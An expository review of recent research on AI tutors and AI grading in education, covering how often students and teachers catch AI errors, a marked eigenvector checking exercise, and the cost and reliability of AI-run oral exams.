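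AI feedback on a student's own work can be wrong too. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), Gemini tutored children in Scratch, a visual programming language. By the study's classroom counts, 555 cases contained a mistake. Gemini missed it in 371 (67%), hinted at it in 33 and correctly identified it in 151. It also reported 48 mistakes that did not exist. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found 137 errors in feedback on wrong answers and 30 in feedback on right ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research in which telling students that a wrong answer was right harmed their learning and was harder for them to detect than other faulty feedback.

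AI tutors can be used without doing harm. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM. Reviewers found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted. Students who worked with it did better on the next topic than those who had human tutors alone or fixed hints. The trial suggests that the kind of chatbot errors whose harm Li's experiment measured can be rare if the task is narrow and a tutor supervises.

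### Does checking need competence or build it?

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, argues that the popular plan to let AI do routine work and teach students to check it may undermine itself in university mathematics. Students come to understand an idea such as a limit largely by computing limits. If AI does the computing from the start, they may never acquire the understanding they need to check its work.

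The argument depends on the type of check. Osano calls a check "bounded" if someone can do it without redoing the work, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. An "unbounded" check needs roughly the same competence as the work itself. In Osano's example, a standard fishery model gives the largest sustainable catch as rK/4, where r is the stock's growth rate and K is the largest stock the lake can support. With invented values of r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 tonnes, the limit is 100 tonnes a year. A chatbot might call this a safe catch, and its arithmetic would be right. But if the true growth rate is 0.36, the limit is 90 tonnes, and taking 100 every year will eventually wipe out the fish. A student who has never worked through the model has no reason to suspect that the answer leaves no margin for error.

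Similar fears about calculators mostly proved wrong, but Osano argues that students had usually learned the basics first, and that a calculator reliably does only a narrow part of the work. A chatbot offers plausible answers to every part, including the choice of model.

Osano concludes from this that students should learn to do a kind of work before they delegate it, and should delegate only what they can verify independently. Osano has no data of their own and accepts that students might build the same understanding in other ways.

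Osano's best evidence is a field experiment by Bastani and co-authors with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Compared with students who never had a GPT-4 tutor, those with unrestricted access to one did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse in the exam. This supports the claim that delegation can weaken learning, but the exam did not test whether students could check AI work. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that comes closer to testing this. AI help left developers who were learning a new programming library worse at reading and debugging code, skills they would need to check it.

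The opposing view is that students can learn by looking for mistakes. In experiments from 2012 and 2013, studying incorrect examples improved students' understanding of decimals and algebra, especially when they had to explain the mistakes. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) makes a similar case for writing counterarguments to AI text. Its evidence is weaker because finding logic in students' counterarguments doesn't show that writing them improved anyone's thinking.

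In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) tested the idea on 220 students in an algorithms course. For the hardest of the four exercises in each homework, half of the students solved the problem themselves, while the others had ChatGPT-4o solve it and then graded its solution, which was usually wrong. The groups swapped roles after the midterm.

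Students who had graded AI answers averaged 60.7 out of 101 on the midterm, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The true difference could plausibly be between 4.8 points in favour of solving and 2.6 in favour of grading. On a final exam question that needed the same idea as an earlier homework problem, the averages were 5.4 and 5.8 out of 15, and again the difference was not significant.

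This result shows that students who do plenty of solving can spend some of their time on checking without obvious harm. The exercise carried 10 of the 100 marks on each homework, and everyone still solved the other three problems. The result doesn't refute Osano, who worries about students learning by checking alone, because nobody in the experiment did that.

### Which teaching methods have evidence

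Solving a problem before asking AI is the best-supported method, though most of the evidence is indirect. Students using the hint-only tutor had to do the work themselves, and they avoided the loss that full answers caused. But the method can't expose an error that the student and the model share, as with the student who reproduced ChatGPT's mistake.

Dickey and colleagues found evidence that finding the error in a given answer is about as good as solving the problem when it replaces a small part of the homework. They suspect that their task required too little of students. They suggest having students identify the first invalid step, construct a case where the method fails, and then repair it, but they did not test this version.

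Comparing several AI answers can mislead students if they choose the most convincing one. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. No model matched the official solution on the first seven questions, but students called a wrong answer right in 68% of their judgements. Choosing the most common answer works better in some subjects than in others. KQED, a US public broadcaster, describes a 2024 study in which taking the most common of ten ChatGPT answers cut the error rate from 25% to zero in basic algebra, but only from 29% to 13% in statistics. Students should learn to treat disagreement between answers as a reason to work the problem out or look it up.

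Tracing claims to their sources is the least tested of the four. Li's participants could use a textbook and a search engine but still missed most errors, so access to sources is not enough. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested shorter chatbot replies. Learners got better at spotting errors of logic but did not consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on what they learned. Teachers who want students to open the source probably have to give marks for it.

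Any exercise in checking AI answers needs to include some correct ones, or students can succeed by objecting to every answer. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends practice on answers that are right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, and right for the wrong reason.

### A classroom exercise

This exercise extends one of Osano's examples and takes about 40 minutes. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrix in the exercise has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it changes any pair (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y).

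Students first spend 15 minutes looking for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors on paper, without AI. The standard method gives (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The teacher then hands out two AI answers and warns that both, one or neither may be right:

| | Eigenvector for 3 | Eigenvector for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer P | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Answer Q | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

Students have 15 minutes to write a verdict on each answer, with a calculation to support it. Answer P is wrong because it swaps the two eigenvectors. The matrix maps (1, −1) to (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1), so its eigenvalue is 1, not 3. The vector (1, 1) maps to (3, 3), so its eigenvalue is 3.

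Answer Q is right, because (2, 2) becomes (6, 6) and (−1, 1) stays the same. Many students will have written (1, 1) and (1, −1) themselves, and some will reject Q because the numbers differ, even though any non-zero multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector. P therefore tests whether students accept a wrong answer, and Q tests whether they reject a correct one.

The last question is why two common quick checks miss the error in P. The checks are that the eigenvalues add up to 4, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and multiply to 3, its determinant. P passes both because they test only the eigenvalues, and its eigenvalues are correct.

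| What the student does | Marks |
|---|---|
| Shows a sensible method in the first attempt, even if it fails | 2 |
| Gives the right verdict on P and on Q | 1 each |
| Supports each verdict with a calculation that settles it | 2 each |
| Corrects P | 1 |
| Explains why the quick checks pass P | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

A student who guesses both verdicts correctly gets only 2 of the 8 marks for the second part. The correction has its own mark because finding an error and fixing it are different skills. In Talkington and Molzahn's 2023 exam, three quarters of the students found nearly all the errors, but 18 of the 28 could not give a fully correct solution.

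The teacher should go through both answers before the lesson ends, since Li's results suggest that students may learn a planted error they don't notice. Nobody has tested this exercise. It also covers only a bounded check, so a later lesson could use the fishery example, where students have to question the assumptions.

### Teachers checking AI grades

Teachers also miss errors in AI marking, even though they know the subject. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did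 not mention the planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. When an expert did not object, the odds that the score was right therefore rose by a factor of only about 1.6 (90/56). The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism, which is a problem for students the AI marks too harshly.

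The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing an AI score with a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct one. Keeping a rating was often sensible when the AI's score was wrong, because the experts had already judged the video independently. But they changed their ratings about as rarely when the AI was right, so a revision is little help in telling whether the AI's score was good. A school that uses such a system should record disagreements as well as final marks, and have someone look into the disagreements.

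The AI still seemed to help. On the scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first ratings, the gain was only 0.05 to 0.10, and no group rated the videos twice without AI for comparison. The clearest benefit was in a single case, where the AI detected that a biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle, an error all 12 experts had missed.

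AI graders can also make the same mistake on a whole class. In the operating systems course that Sarne and colleagues studied, an AI reviewer marked students' code. Staff had supplied a faulty file with one assignment, and the reviewer took points off 148 of the 216 submissions because of it. Only 13 appeals followed, but the course gave 7 points back to every affected student. When the researchers reran the reviewer on a sample of submissions, its scores for the same work never varied by more than 3 points, so marking everything twice would probably have repeated the error. Counting how often each deduction occurs is a better check, because a fault in two thirds of a class's work may well come from the assignment.

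### Finding out whether a student understands

Good homework no longer shows that the student understands it, and it was never perfect evidence. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed automatic tests struggled to explain their own code. In the course Sarne and colleagues studied, at least half of the students in every group scored 100 on the automatic tests.

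The obvious remedy is to ask students about their answers. After the matrix exercise, a teacher could ask what happens if both 2s become 3s. (The eigenvectors stay the same and the eigenvalues become 4 and 2.) A student who copied the answer will find that hard to explain. The main obstacle is time. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, describes scale as the most consistent objection to oral exams. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) says that, apart from examining doctoral theses, universities often use oral exams only for marks near a grade boundary and other special cases.

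AI examiners cut the cost sharply. Sarne and colleagues had one ask each student three questions about specific lines of their code, which the student answered by typing. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used a spoken exam about students' projects in a business school course. Sarne and colleagues also cite a large course in which staff did the questioning:

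| | Staff | AI, typed | AI, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 628 | 247 | 73 |
| Length of one exam | 5 minutes | 16 minutes | 22 to 30 minutes on average |
| Cost | About 180 staff hours for two exams each | At most $1.37 per exam for the AI model | $0.29 to $0.96 per exam for grading, plus a voice subscription |
| Correlation between a student's two scores | 0.34 | 0.31 | Not reported |

*The typed exams also took about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time to run and about 80 hours to build.*

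The last row is a reason to be cautious about relying on one short exam, whoever conducts it. The AI grader was consistent. When it graded the same transcripts five more times, all five scores were within 5 points of each other in 44 of 50 cases. Most of the variation between a student's two scores must therefore come from the questions, the student's answers on the day, and real differences in how well the student understood each assignment. If all of that variation were measurement error, the formula for averaging several readers' scores would give a reliability of 0.47 for two exams and 0.69 for five, and it would take nine exams to reach 0.8.

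Some evidence suggests that the typed exam measures more than noise. On the third assignment, students' exam scores correlated at 0.42 with their average grades in the rest of their degree, while the AI's scores for the quality of their code had almost no correlation with those grades. Longer answers earned higher marks, but adjusting for length lowered the exam's correlation only to 0.35. Nobody compared the exam scores with a human examiner's, so it's unclear how much they reflect understanding of the code.

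Ipeirotis and Rizakos had three models grade each spoken exam, then let each model read the others' assessments and revise its own. In the first group of students, perfect agreement on individual marks rose from 29% to 74%, but models that have read each other's reasons no longer give independent opinions. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded that group's exams. The instructor was more lenient than two of the three models, but accepted most of their stricter marks after reading the evidence. This is weak support for those marks, because the instructor had already seen the models' arguments.

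Spoken exams have drawbacks for students too. In the first group, 83% of survey respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one, partly because the examiner asked several questions at once and interrupted pauses for thought. After the researchers changed the system, the figure in the next group was 63%. Some international students said they knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure. Typing gives students time to revise an answer, although it may favour those who write more.

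Students also need a person to appeal to. In Sarne's course, students filed only five appeals against the AI's oral examination, and the teaching assistants upheld all five.
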